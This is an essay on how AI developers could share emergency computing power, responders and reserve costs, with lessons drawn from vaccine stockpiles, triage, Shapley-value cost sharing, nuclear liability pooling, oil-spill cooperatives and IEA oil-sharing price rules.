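The four agencies decide by consensus. They consider how the outbreak is developing, how the country plans to vaccinate, how much the stockpile holds, what vaccine the country already has and whether it can run a campaign. Applicants must supply supporting evidence, including laboratory confirmation and proof that they can keep the vaccine cold. According to WHO's *Oral Cholera vaccine stockpile*, an agency working in the country may apply on the health ministry's behalf. This helps a government too overwhelmed to do the paperwork.

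Under the targets, a country should apply within seven days of confirming an outbreak. The WHO then has one day to circulate the request, the agencies have two working days to decide once they have the information they need, and UNICEF has seven days to deliver. Vaccination should start within ten days of delivery.

The process has been much slower in practice. Maffioli and Lu (2025) examined requests from African countries between 2013 and 2019 in *Allocation of Oral Cholera Vaccines in Africa*. On average, governments applied about 300 days after the last recorded outbreak, agencies took 10.4 days to decide, and delivery took another 84 days. Some requests made years after an outbreak raise the 300-day average, and the sample includes some preventive vaccination, which is less urgent. But *Global oral cholera vaccine use, 2013–2018* also reports a median of three months between an emergency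 and the first round of vaccination.

Response times varied widely. In Nigeria in 2017, the ICG approved a first request at once and some 915,000 doses of cholera vaccine arrived ten days later, according to *The reactive vaccination campaign against cholera emergency in camps*. A second request took nine days to approve, and the doses took a month to arrive. *Uganda's cholera elimination journey in a cholera endemic region of Africa* records that an emergency campaign in Hoima, Uganda, began only after the 2018 outbreak had ended. In Bududa, health workers used doses left over from an earlier campaign to start without delay, which seems to have shortened the outbreak. A small local reserve can therefore be more useful than a claim on a large distant one.

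The decision took up only a small part of the delay. An AI pool with an excellent allocation rule would also be slow if A needed a week to write its request and B needed another week to clear its machines. A could write most of its request in advance and add only the facts of the emergency when one occurs.

Allocation by need also favours applicants who are good at applying. Maffioli and Lu estimated that an outbreak raised a country's chance of receiving vaccine a month later by about 80 percentage points in countries without a crisis, but by only about 4 points in countries with many refugees and armed conflicts. The estimates are imprecise, and war makes delivery harder under any allocation rule. Still, the places least able to apply for or receive help may need it most, and a developer that has just lost its internal systems would be in a similar position.

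The ICG often has to refuse all or part of a request. In Maffioli and Lu's data, African countries requested 88.1 million doses, the agencies approved 73.6 million and 50.6 million arrived. In 2019 the ICG approved only 48 per cent of the cholera vaccine doses requested worldwide, according to the Global Task Force on Cholera Control (GTFCC, 2020). The ICG turned down four requests because the outbreak was clearly declining or over and two because the risk was low. Two other countries received vaccine only for the areas at very high risk.

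When the shortage worsened in 2022, the ICG also suspended the standard two-dose course and gave everybody one dose so that the remaining vaccine would reach more people, as the IFRC explained. One dose protects for about six months, while two can protect for years. Even so, countries requested 61 million doses in 2024 and the ICG approved 40 million, according to New Kerala. WHO (2025) reported that the stockpile held 3.6 million doses in May 2025, below its minimum of five million.

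AI developers could ration computing power in the same way, by limiting what each loan can be used for. Every company in trouble might first get enough to run a safe older model, and none would get enough to retrain its faulty model until all of them were stable.

More production eventually eased the cholera vaccine shortage. Annual output rose from around 30 million doses in 2022 to about 80 million in 2025, and the ICG approved 71 million that year, according to allAfrica's *WHO Reports Latest Global Trends in Cholera, Meningitis and Plague*. Preventive campaigns resumed in early 2026, after more than three years in which the limited doses went to emergencies instead. allAfrica's *Preventive Cholera Vaccination Resumes Globally* reports that the first 20 million doses went to Mozambique, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Bangladesh under allocation criteria set by the GTFCC.

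The ICG faced a much harder case in Congo's 2026 Ebola outbreak, because the stockpiled vaccine, Ervebo, targets a different species of the virus and nobody knew whether it would protect people against this one. The government applied in August, and within about a week the ICG released 70,000 doses. According to allAfrica's *WHO and Africa CDC Welcome the Allocation of Ebola Vaccines*, 50,000 were for health and frontline workers and 20,000 for a clinical trial. Congo said it had also requested another 500,000 doses, according to Xinhua's *DR Congo to use Ervebo vaccine in Ebola outbreak after 70,000-dose allocation* (2026). The whole stockpile is meant to hold that many. The ICG gave priority to the workers treating others and used part of the first release to learn whether more doses would help. A pool could likewise give a company a small block of chips to test a repair before committing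 hundreds.

The four agencies can exercise this much judgement partly because none of them wants the vaccine for itself. Competing companies would have to leave such decisions to independent assessors, as in the draft trigger for safety incidents.

### Triage for responders

None of the four rules works for responders, because they have to be assigned in whole teams. The three companies together have twelve responders, enough for three teams of four. If A needs one team and B and C need two each, the proportional rule gives A six-tenths of a team.

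Doctors with too many patients use *triage*. They sort patients by how much difference treatment would make, and first treat those who will do badly without it and well with it. Patients who will recover anyway can wait, and those whom treatment can't save have to wait too. Assessors would apply the same method to the companies by estimating the loss in each emergency with no team, one team and two teams.

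| Expected loss | No team | One team | Two teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 15 |
| B | 120 | 100 | 30 |
| C | 150 | 140 | 135 |

Sending one team to A and two to B prevents losses of 70 + 90 = 160. C gets no team, even though its loss is the largest, because most of the damage there has already happened. Sending one team to each looks fair but prevents only 70 + 20 + 10 = 100. If the assessors had met requests in order of loss, largest first, C would have had two teams and B one, preventing only 35.

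The assessors have to compare whole plans. A first team at B prevents a loss of only 20, so an assessor who placed one team at a time might never send B a second team, which would prevent another 70.

Nobody will know these numbers on the first day. The assessors could instead ask whether the damage is still spreading, whether the company's own staff can stop it, and whether a team would change the outcome within a day or two. They should reassess as they learn more, but they shouldn't move teams too readily, since a team has to learn a new set of systems each time it moves. Where two cases look equal, drawing lots is quicker than arguing and gives neither company a reason to suspect favouritism.

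C will find it hard to accept getting nobody after promising six of the twelve responders. Letting each company keep a minimum at home would help, but it would leave fewer responders for triage. If C kept four, the other eight would make only two teams. Sending one to A and one to B, or both to B, would prevent losses of 90, compared with 160 with all three teams. C's own team would prevent another 10, so the guarantee would increase the group's losses by 60.

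### What should give a company a claim

Every rule depends on some measure of what each company deserves. The table shows how 100 units would be divided on five grounds, assuming that A's emergency endangers outsiders and that C would pay the most per unit, followed by B.

| Ground | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past use (100, 300 and 600 units) | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Present need (claims of 40, 50 and 60) | 27 | 33 | 40 |
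| Contribution (10, 30 and 60) | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Harm to outsiders (A's claim comes first) | 40 | 27 | 33 |
| Willingness to pay (highest bids first) | 0 | 40 | 60 |

Compute could be divided according to each company's past use, which is quick to establish and which a company can't invent after the emergency starts. Past use also roughly reflects how many customers depend on each company. An auditor could check it against data-centre meters, electricity bills and invoices for rented chips. But this method favours companies that are already large, and figures for past use soon go out of date in this industry.

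Allocating by present need directs help to where it can do some good, which is the purpose of a pool. But need is also the easiest criterion to exaggerate. To check a company's claim, the assessors would want to see its incident records, its remaining capacity, the optional work it has paused and its plan for using the loan. Embedded evaluators could confirm much of this within hours, but without them an outsider would mostly rely on the company's own account.

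Dividing by contribution gives companies a reason to keep good reserves and gives C a reason to join. Contribution is also the easiest of the five grounds to verify, because members must inspect and test the reserves anyway. But used alone, it defeats the purpose of pooling in a shared emergency. It works better as a condition, so that a company that neglected its reserve receives less. The IEA's formula has this effect because it assumes every country has the stocks it promised.

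Harm to outsiders deserves weight because no company bears all of it. Hugging Face's losses in July 2026, for example, would not have appeared in OpenAI's claim. Similarly, when gas is short, European Union rules protect households and essential social services ahead of most industry. For an AI model, assessors could count the users, find out whether hospitals or power companies rely on it, and test how easily the fault causes damage. Companies may be reluctant to help the assessors, because admitting that a model endangers the public moves them up the queue but may also bring lawsuits. A careless company may also create the most danger and so get the most help. The members can deal with that afterwards through the bill, since withholding help would punish the outsiders too.

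The argument for allocating by willingness to pay is that only A knows what a unit is worth to it, and a bid of real money is more believable than a claim on a form. Nobody has to verify A's need, only its ability to pay. But bids reflect wealth as well as need, so C could outbid A for units that matter much more to A. C could also bid just to keep units from a competitor. Bids also leave out harm to outsiders unless the law makes the company pay for it. Bidding suits spare capacity left after the urgent claims are met better than it suits the urgent claims themselves.

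### A combined rule

The three companies could combine these grounds by using some to set limits and others to rank claims. For computing power, the rule might have four parts:

1. The administrator caps each claim at the size of the pool, and counts companies under common control as one.
2. Units that assessors think necessary to stop harm to outsiders come first.
3. Equal awards divides the rest for the first three days, and the proportional rule takes over once the assessors have checked the claims.
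4. A company that is itself in an emergency gets at least half as many units as it put in.

Suppose the claims are again 40, 50 and 60, and A needs 20 of its 40 units to stop a faulty model from harming the public. A gets those 20 first, which leaves 80 units for the remaining claims of 20, 50 and 60. The equal awards rule then gives A another 20, for a total of 40, and gives B and C 30 each. If the assessors later confirm all three claims, the proportional rule changes the totals to about 32 for A, 31 for B and 37 for C.

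C contributed 60 units but can use only 30 at first, the guaranteed half. Without the pool, its own 60 units would have met its whole claim. Guaranteeing C all 60 would solve this problem but leave A and B with only the 40 units they contributed themselves. C will therefore accept the smaller guarantee only if it expects to gain enough from the pool in other emergencies, or if A and B pay part of the cost of its reserve.

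## Sharing the cost of keeping a reserve

C wants A and B to pay towards its reserve, and they can reply that they may never use it. Charging only for use would raise nothing in a year when nobody needed the reserve, while idle machines and waiting staff would cost just as much. New Zealand's gas industry pays separately for readiness and for work. Under Gas Industry Co.'s *CCO Service Provider Agreement fees variation effective 1 July 2025*, the firm that manages gas emergencies receives a base fee of NZ$555,000, plus hourly rates if an emergency happens.

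A reserve makes every member safer whoever pays for it, so each would like the others to pay. A could stay out of the pool and bet that B and C will help anyway if A's faulty model endangers the public. Oil companies face a similar temptation with equipment for cleaning up spills. Many belong to a cooperative, Oil Spill Response Limited, which guarantees a response only to its members. Non-members have to sign a separate contract at different rates and may get no help, according to the cooperative's *Activate Us*.

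### The stand-alone test

Suppose that separate reserves would cost A $10 million a year, B $20 million and C $40 million. If only one of them has an emergency at a time, a shared reserve the size of C's is enough for all three and costs $40 million a year instead of $70 million. The table shows three ways to divide the bill.

| Illustrative figures ($ million a year) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
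| Own reserve | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Equal shares | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Shares proportional to need | 5.7 | 11.4 | 22.9 |
| Shapley value | 3.3 | 8.3 | 28.3 |

The *stand-alone test* requires that no member, and no group of members, pays more than it would for a reserve of its own. Equal shares fail because A would pay 13.3 when its own reserve would cost 10, and A and B together would pay 26.7 when a reserve for the two of them would cost 20.

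Economists call the set of all divisions that pass this test the *core*. Here A can pay at most 10, and A and B together at most 20. C therefore pays at least 20, the cost of the extra capacity that only C needs. A division in which C pays the whole 40 also passes the test, so the companies still have to agree on who pays the other $20 million a year.

Proportional shares pass in this example but can fail when one member needs much more than the others. If C's need doubles to 80 and the others' needs stay the same, the proportional shares become 7.3, 14.5 and 58.2. A and B would then pay 21.8 between them, so they would do better to leave and keep their own reserve for 20.

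### The airport problem

The Shapley value in the table comes from a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It is based on what each company would pay if the companies joined one at a time and each paid whatever its arrival added to the cost. If A joins first, then B, then C, they pay 10, 10 and 20. If C joins first, it pays 40 and the others pay nothing. Each company's share is its average payment over all six possible orders. A pays 10 in the two orders where it joins first and nothing in the other four, so its share is 3.3.

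With 20 companies there would be more than two billion billion orders, but there is a shortcut for reserves like this one. Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, studied how airlines should share the cost of a runway. A runway long enough for the largest plane also serves the smaller ones at no extra cost, just as a reserve big enough for C also serves A and B. An existing rule for landing charges divided the runway into stretches and split the cost of each stretch equally among the planes that needed it. Littlechild and Owen proved that this rule gives exactly the Shapley value.

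| Part of the reserve ($ million a year) | Cost | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part, which all three need | 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Second part, which B and C need | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Third part, which only C needs | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 28.3 |

Under this rule, a company never pays for capacity that only larger members need. If C's need doubles to 80, A and B still pay 3.3 and 8.3, and C pays the rest. *Cost allocation and airport problems* (Thomson, 2014) cites a proof that this is the only rule that has this property and charges members with equal needs the same amount. *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees* (Dubey, 1982) derives the same rule from a different set of fairness properties. One of them lets an administrator divide the bills for chips and for staff separately and add up the results, provided that the members rank in the same order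 of need for both.

C may still object, because the Shapley value saves A two-thirds of what it would spend alone but saves C less than a third. If the companies split the total saving of 30 equally instead, A would pay nothing, B 10 and C 30, which would be worse for C. If they kept payments as equal as the stand-alone test allows, A and B would pay 10 each and C 20. All of these divisions are in the core, so the companies would have to bargain over which one to use. The Shapley value is probably the easiest to defend to each company's board, because the calculation takes four lines and nobody pays for capacity it doesn't need.

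All of this assumes one emergency at a time. To handle any two emergencies at once, the companies need capacity for the two largest, which costs 60. Their Shapley shares are then 6.7, 16.7 and 36.7, and each company saves only 3.3. They should therefore agree on how many emergencies the reserve must cover at once before they negotiate shares.

One company can keep a reserve that another pays for. Suppose the $40 million pays for the 100 units in the running example, of which A keeps 10, B 30 and C 60, at $0.4 million each. A spends $4 million, B $12 million and C $24 million. To reach the Shapley shares, C has to pay about $0.7 million to A and $3.7 million to B, even though it keeps the most units, because its own emergencies make the reserve so large. If C kept all 100 units itself, A and B would together owe it $11.7 million.

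### What flu vaccine makers pay

Makers of flu vaccines, drugs and tests rely on a WHO network of laboratories that tracks the virus. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO's member states adopted in 2011, the companies that use the network together pay WHO $28 million a year, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*.

The governments first set the total at half of the network's running costs, which they estimated at $56.5 million for 2010, and left until later the question of how to divide it among the companies. IP-Watch's *At WHO, Pharma Suggests Payment Plan For Influenza Virus Use* (2012) describes WHO's advisers still discussing the formula with drug companies and civil society groups more than a year after the agreement was adopted. The companies made their first payments in 2012, and a 2016 review for WHO concluded that involving them had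 won their strong support.

As the review describes the formula, each company places itself in one of 23 bands according to its average annual sales of influenza products. Each band has a weight, and

payment = total × (company's weight ÷ sum of all companies' weights)

If three companies with weights of 1, 4 and 9 (illustrative figures) split $28 million, they pay $2 million, $8 million and $18 million. If a fourth company then reports a weight of 6, the first three owe $1.4 million, $5.6 million and $12.6 million. WHO therefore can't send bills until it has everyone's figures. It contacted 256 companies and institutions in 2015, and only 90 replied. AI developers could avoid this problem by fixing the weights for a year at a time and correcting errors in the next year's bill. The sales bands would suit them because each company reveals only a range, not its actual sales.

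The contribution is not legally binding, but WHO collected 96 per cent of the money due for 2013 and 2014. By March 2016 it had received only $18.8 million for 2015, mostly because one large company had not yet paid. A pool with three members would be even more exposed to a late payer. *Balancing Innovation and Equity*, a 2025 article, finds that most manufacturers still pay, though some are frustrated with how WHO spends the money. Over 15 years the scheme has raised $350 million, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*.

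Two of the complaints in the 2016 review would probably come up in any pool. Companies that rarely used the network, mostly makers of diagnostic tests, thought it unfair to pay every year. The review answered that they were still selling products that past access had helped them develop. Other critics asked why WHO kept collecting when it had not spent the share of the money set aside for pandemic response. But a reserve is meant to stay unspent until an emergency, and AI developers should expect the same question from their finance departments after a few years without one.

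The total is also out of date. The review estimated that the network cost about $122 million to run in 2016, though it had complete figures from only 19 laboratories. Half of that would be $61 million, but the companies still pay $28 million, less than a quarter of the 2016 estimate.

### Nuclear equipment and nuclear accidents

After the Fukushima accident of 2011, American reactor owners set up two shared equipment centres, near Memphis and Phoenix. The centres hold portable pumps, generators and other equipment that can reach any reactor in the country within 24 hours, and each plant keeps some equipment of its own for the first hours. The centres are so far apart that a single disaster is unlikely to destroy both. If every plant needs much the same pumps, sharing the cost of the centres is an airport problem in which all the planes are the same size, and the Shapley value is an equal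 share per plant. AI developers' needs differ far more, so dividing the cost among them is harder.

The owners also share the cost of compensating the public after an accident, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance, for which the average site paid a premium of about $1.5 million in 2025, according to NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (the NRC is the US nuclear regulator). If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally:

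charge per reactor = (damage − $500 million) ÷ 95

Damage of $2.4 billion, for example, would cost owners $20 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. The Code of Federal Regulations caps the charge at $158.026 million per reactor for each accident, plus a possible surcharge, and at $24.714 million in any one year. An owner that owed the maximum would need seven annual payments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the surcharge can add 5 per cent, so the two layers together could raise at most about $16.3 billion for one accident.

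The owners have never had to pay this second layer. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million. The law requires the cap to be adjusted for inflation at least every five years, according to the NRC's *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023). The latest adjustment raised it from $131.056 million, according to Morgan Lewis's *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments* (2023). A rule like this would have helped the flu contribution keep its value.

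Critics regard the cap as a subsidy, because the industry wouldn't pay the full cost of the worst accidents it could cause. The Congressional Research Service compares the cap with the damage from Fukushima, where three reactors released radiation and media estimates put the damage above $90 billion. For a similar accident at an American plant, liability would be limited to $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about the rest. Supporters reply that victims get money faster and more reliably than they would through ordinary lawsuits.

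For AI developers, a scheme like this could compensate outsiders such as Hugging Face, and it would cost members almost nothing until something went wrong. The international fund for oil pollution from tankers works in a similar way. It levied £15 million on its contributors after a spill from the *Marine Honour* led to claims in Singapore and Malaysia, according to ISCO's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*. But charging afterwards works only for things that money can still buy once the emergency has started. Members would still have to pay every year for trained responders and for data centres that are ready to be emptied, because a company can't arrange either in a month, as it can with cash.

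An equal charge also depends on what counts as one reactor. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors counts as a single reactor, so its operator would owe at most $165.9 million, rather than $995.6 million for six separate charges. Reactors under 100 megawatts don't contribute to the second layer. AI has no obvious equivalent of a reactor. If the pool charged per model or per data centre, companies would soon look for ways to count two as one so that they could pay less.

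### Oil-spill cooperatives and the limit on one member's share

Spill cooperatives charge members a fee to belong and then charge them again for most of what they use. Membership of Oil Spill Response Limited (OSRL) includes up to five advisers on site at no extra cost, according to *Member Response Services*. OSRL's *Scale of Fees 2020* (2020) lists one daily member rate for equipment on standby and another for equipment in use, with separate rates for non-members. Under OSRL's *Service Level Agreement* (2022), a member that calls out staff also pays to replace them with fresh teams every two to three weeks. Including free advisers is sensible, because a company that has to pay from the first hour may wait too long to call.

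Cooperatives also have to stop one large spill from using up everything. Oil companies' published spill plans commonly describe a limit of half the cooperative's equipment available at the time. This limit works when there are many members and each needs only a small part of the stock. It would be a bad bargain for A, B and C. With a shared reserve costing $40 million, C could draw only $20 million worth, half of what it needs. To let C draw the full $40 million, the companies would have to keep a reserve costing $80 million, which is more than the $70 million they would spend separately. A small pool would do better to let one member take everything at first, provided it returns some if a second emergency begins.

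### Revenue, compute, risk or expected use

Calculating the Shapley value requires a figure for each company's need, and the companies may not agree on those figures. They could instead base fees on something easier to observe. This table shows how the $40 million would be divided on four such bases. It assumes that A, B and C earn 5, 55 and 40 per cent of their combined revenue, and it uses the running example's figures for computing capacity and for the chance of an emergency (60, 30 and 10 per cent).

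| Basis (illustrative, $ million a year) | A | B | C | Stand-alone test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2 | 22 | 16 | Fails: B could have its own reserve for 20 |
| Compute | 4 | 12 | 24 | Passes |
| Risk created | 24 | 12 | 4 | Fails: A could have its own for 10 |
| Expected use (chance × size of need) | 15 | 15 | 10 | Fails: A could have its own for 10 |

Revenue is the fairest measure of what a company can afford, and accountants already audit it. But it is a poor measure of how large a reserve a company needs, and revenue from AI can be hard to separate from the rest. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and AI contributes to that in ways no auditor could isolate. Revenue also fluctuates. Manufacturers of flu products have complained that their payments change from year to year and are hard to budget for, and AI revenues are much less steady than vaccine sales.

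The administrator already has to measure compute to set each member's reserve obligation, so basing fees on compute adds little work. The fee should be based on all the compute a company controls, including what it rents, because otherwise a developer that rents all its chips would pay nothing. It should also exclude compute used for safety research, for the same reason the reserve obligation does. Compute passes the test here partly because the larger companies in the example also have larger needs, but a small company with a very dangerous model would pay too little.

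Charging members according to risk gives them a more direct reason to be careful than the other bases do, but risk is hard to measure. A 2007 US law requires American suppliers of nuclear equipment to cover the country's contribution to an international compensation fund, under a formula meant to reflect risk. The Department of Energy was still developing that formula in February 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. AI developers have only a few years of incidents to work from, compared with decades of accident statistics in nuclear engineering. Raising a member's fee after each incident would be simpler, but members would then report fewer incidents.

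Expected use has the same measurement problem. It is also a poor basis for sharing standing costs, because a reserve of a given size costs the same to keep ready whether the pool uses it once a decade or twice a year. A company that has frequent small emergencies should pay for them through the charge for use. Its share of the reserve's standing cost should depend on the size of its largest emergency.

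Members could instead let each company declare its own need, charge it the Shapley value on that figure, and cap its claims at the same figure. If B declares a need of 10 instead of 20, its fee falls from 8.3 to 3.3, but it can draw only half of what it would need in a bad emergency. A company that exaggerates pays for capacity it won't use. Assessors therefore have less to do during the emergency, when they have least time. This method works less well for harm to outsiders, because a company has no reason to buy cover for losses that fall on somebody else. So the agreement could set a minimum declaration for any developer whose models are in wide public use.

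### Joining late, leaving and being unable to pay

A new member with a modest need lowers what every existing member pays. If company D joins with a need of 30, the reserve still costs 40, and the Shapley value becomes 2.5 for A, 5.8 for B, 10.8 for D and 20.8 for C. If D needs 60, the reserve has to grow, but A, B and C still pay less than before because D pays for all the added capacity and shares the cost of the original reserve. Thomson shows that most standard rules for airport problems have this property, so existing members have little financial reason to keep newcomers out.

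The members do have reason to worry about when D joins, because a company that can join at any time will wait until it sees trouble coming. A waiting period of, say, six months before a new member's first claim would prevent this. The new member would pay non-member rates for any help in the meantime. D should also pay towards what the others have already built. If they spent $24 million on software that will last six years (again illustrative) and D joins halfway through, $12 million of its value remains. D's share of the reserve's cost is 27 per cent, so it would pay about $3.3 million to join.

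Departures have the opposite effect. If C leaves, A and B need a reserve costing only 20, but A's share rises from 3.3 to 5 and B's from 8.3 to 15. A year's notice would give them time to shrink the reserve or find another member. Notice alone is not enough in schemes that charge after the event, because members would leave as soon as they saw the bill. A departing company should remain liable for emergencies that began while it was a member. The first reactor at San Onofre in California closed in 1992 but is still one of the 95 reactors in the Price-Anderson scheme.

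Some members will have trouble paying even a fair share. WHO lets flu manufacturers pay in instalments, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives developers of advanced reactors a discount. The NRC charges by the hour for work such as reviewing applications and recovers most of the rest of its budget through annual fees on licence holders, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). The full rate is $318 an hour, but advanced reactor developers have paid $148 for certain work since October 2025 (NRC, 2025). A small AI developer could also contribute in kind, for example by lending an evaluator to the pool for a few weeks a year.

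Price-Anderson requires each owner to show every year, before any accident, that it could pay the charge, for example with a bank's letter of credit, a surety bond or accounts showing it has the cash. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, if an owner still doesn't pay, the NRC may pay on its behalf and take a claim on its property. If the NRC finds that the owner could repay the money but the owner doesn't do so within 120 days, the NRC moves to suspend its licence. A pool of companies has no licences to suspend, so it would have to rely more on guarantees from a bank or a parent company.

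If A can afford only 1 instead of 3.3, B and C should still want it in the pool. As long as A's emergencies don't coincide with theirs, covering A requires no extra capacity, so B and C together pay 39 instead of 40. But B could use the same argument to reduce its own share of 8.3, leaving C to pay for almost everything. Members should therefore tie any discount to something a company can't easily manipulate, such as audited revenue across its whole corporate group, and let the discount expire after two or three years.

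## Setting the price of help given in an emergency

Standing fees pay B and C for being ready to help A, but not for the help itself. When B lends machines to A, B has to run them and may have to turn away its own customers. Before A is desperate for help, the companies should agree on how much of this cost A will repay.

### Four prices for the same loan

Suppose B lends A 10 units for ten days, or 100 unit-days. Each unit-day costs B 1 to run. Customers paid 3 per unit-day before the crisis and will pay 9 during it, because several developers are short of computing power at once. (All figures for the three companies are again illustrative.) B could lend for free, charge only its running costs, or charge either market price. The middle columns compare B's position with what it would have earned by not lending.

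| Price | A's bill | B's gain or loss if the machines would have stood idle | If existing customers would have paid 3 | If new customers would have paid 9 | A's gain from borrowing 50 extra unit-days and reselling them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | −100 | −300 | −900 | 450 |
| Running costs | 100 | 0 | −200 | −800 | 400 |
| Before the crisis | 300 | +200 | 0 | −600 | 300 |
| During the crisis | 900 | +800 | +600 | 0 | 0 |

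Charging only running costs leaves B 200 worse off if it has to interrupt its existing customers, because the charge doesn't cover the income B gives up. The pre-crisis price does cover that income. At the crisis price, B would gain 600 by cutting off customers who pay 3 and lending to A instead, so it might be too eager to help.

At any price below 9, A can profit by borrowing more computing power than it needs and renting out the surplus. A ban on resale would help only a little, because A could use the borrowed machines and rent out its own. Charging the crisis price of 9 removes the temptation, but it triples A's bill from 300 to 900 during the emergency. If A has 500 in cash, it can't pay the higher bill.

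The companies can set different prices for different kinds of help. A price of 3 is enough for B's reserve, because B has already promised to lend it. B can refuse to lend anything beyond its reserve, so A would have to pay whatever B will accept for that, probably close to 9. If an audit later finds that A didn't need some of what it borrowed, A could owe 9 for each of those unit-days instead of 3. That removes the profit from borrowing too much only if audits always catch the excess. If they catch it half the time, the charge has to be 15 so that A pays 9 on average.

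Even at a price of 3, B may earn 600 less than it would by selling at the crisis price. If C lends nothing, it can sell at 9 and perhaps pick up B's customers as well. The two could share B's loss in proportion to their reserves of 30 and 60 units, with C paying B 400. Oil companies also worried that the burden of sharing would fall unevenly. By 1985, according to GAO, every IEA member except the United States had or was drafting rules to spread that burden fairly among the oil companies in its territory. Of 15 American companies that answered a GAO survey, 12 wanted their government to ensure fair sharing or be ready to do so.

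If an emergency affects only A, computing power stays plentiful elsewhere and its price stays near 3. A fixed price then mainly stops B from exploiting A's lack of alternatives. The choice between the two market prices matters when the shortage is widespread, as it was in the oil crises.

### How the IEA came to accept market prices

A country's supply right under the IEA treaty determines how much oil it can receive in an emergency, but not what it pays. The treaty bases the price on "comparable commercial transactions", which can be interpreted in different ways. Companies sell some oil at term prices, which a contract keeps fairly stable for months, and some at spot prices, which can change every day. In a crisis, the spot price can be far higher than the term price.

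In 1975 the members adopted more detailed rules. As far as possible, an emergency was not to raise prices, and nobody was to make abnormal profits or losses from it. Companies had to charge other firms about as much as they charged their own affiliates, and to use term prices instead of spot prices.

These rules assumed that term prices would still be available in a crisis. Oil companies reported that term prices disappeared during the Iranian disruption of 1978–79 and that buyers could find oil only at spot prices. The industry's advisory board asked the agency to drop its preference for term prices. The US government also opposed the preference, which it considered inconsistent with the treaty and with American energy policy. Some other governments feared that using spot prices in an emergency would substantially raise the price of crude oil.

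The argument went on for several years. Under the sharing system, companies would first rearrange their own deliveries, then make offers that the agency would match with requests. Governments would order shipments only if a gap remained. According to the IEA history, it became increasingly hard to imagine companies voluntarily sending oil to another member country for less than they could get elsewhere. A price below the market would have left governments to order most of the shipments.

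In December 1983 the Governing Board decided that comparable transactions could include any type of transaction in the market, and deleted the wording on term prices and abnormal profits. GAO pointed out that the price could now be anything from an old contract price to the peak spot price. In the example, A could offer 300 and B could demand 900, and both would be following the rule. Twelve of the American companies in GAO's survey wanted the market price at the time of shipment, but only three of them thought the decision had settled the matter.

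The Board simplified the rule again in October 1994. Governments kept control of their own price policies, and buyers and sellers were to negotiate a price based on comparable transactions. Over two decades, the members had moved most of the way from charging the pre-crisis price to charging the crisis price. This made willing sellers easier to find, but buyers had to bargain during an emergency.

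A government could also prevent a deal by holding down prices at home. The IEA studied its members' policies between 1978 and 1982, when oil prices rose steeply, and found that 18 of the 21 had price controls throughout. Eight of those had no supply difficulties, and seven had some difficulties but no significant shortages. The other three faced more serious trouble, or expected to, because importers could not pass on the full cost of replacement oil. The controls seem to have done the most harm where they forced importers to sell at a loss. A fixed price for emergency computing power would likewise make lenders lose money if it did not cover the income they gave up.

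The agency's staff also worried that a country could keep refusing expensive oil while its unused rights built up from month to month. They suggested suspending those rights if the country turned down a reasonable price and would not accept arbitration. The members did not take up the idea.

### An arbitration centre with a narrow remit

Oil companies wanted a way to settle disputes because an order to ship oil to another member might force them to break a contract, and the customer could sue. In 1977 their advisory board proposed a centre modelled on the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. The companies hoped it would hear claims against governments as well as between companies. According to the IEA history, governments were willing to consider the effect on a company before ordering a shipment, but they refused to accept liability for its costs.

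The Dispute Settlement Centre, which the Governing Board set up in July 1980, could therefore hear only disputes between the buyer and seller in a particular deal under the sharing system, or between the parties to an exchange of oil. These disputes might concern late delivery, breach of contract or the cost of diverting a ship. The Centre could not consider the countries' own rights and obligations, and it could act only if both sides consented in writing.

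The IEA chose a panel of specialist arbitrators in advance and expected the centre to be quicker and cheaper than the alternatives. But price disputes usually start before there is a contract, and the centre had no power to settle a negotiation or decide what oil should cost in an emergency. It could interpret an agreed price clause, though GAO thought this might take six months or longer. GAO criticised the IEA for having no mechanism, such as compulsory binding arbitration, to resolve price disputes promptly. It also conceded that this might not matter in practice, since countries in a major crisis might want oil badly enough to pay whatever sellers asked.

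Nobody had used the centre by 1994, because the members had never activated the sharing system. Under its design, a government that ordered a company to supply oil could authorise the company to insist that the buyer accept arbitration. This would suit a pool of AI developers too, but they could get the same result more simply by all consenting to arbitration when they join, before any of them knows who will borrow.

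### Gas for a neighbour's households

European governments have tried to define the price of compulsory help more closely. *Regulation (EU) 2017/1938 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) created a duty to share gas when a severe shortage leaves a neighbouring country unable to supply its "solidarity protected" customers, such as households and essential social services. A country with a direct pipeline connection to that neighbour must cut supplies to its own unprotected customers, mostly industry, as far as necessary. It may keep gas flowing to power plants if the electricity system would suffer severe damage without them. The country in trouble can ask for help only after it has tried all market-based measures and everything in its emergency plan.

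The country that receives the gas must promptly pay the helper "fair compensation". Under the original text, this covers at least the gas, the helper's other reasonable costs, and any compensation the helper has to pay after court or arbitration proceedings. Reasonable costs can include the cost of measures the helper set up in advance. The two governments may also agree on damages for the factories that lose their gas. If the EU incurs liability, the country that received the gas reimburses it, unless the EU acted unlawfully.

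Compensation must not give companies a reason to withhold resources until the government steps in. Suppose a factory could sell its gas voluntarily for 5 today, but would receive 8 in compensation if the government cut off its supply tomorrow (illustrative figures). The factory would wait, and the shortage would get worse.

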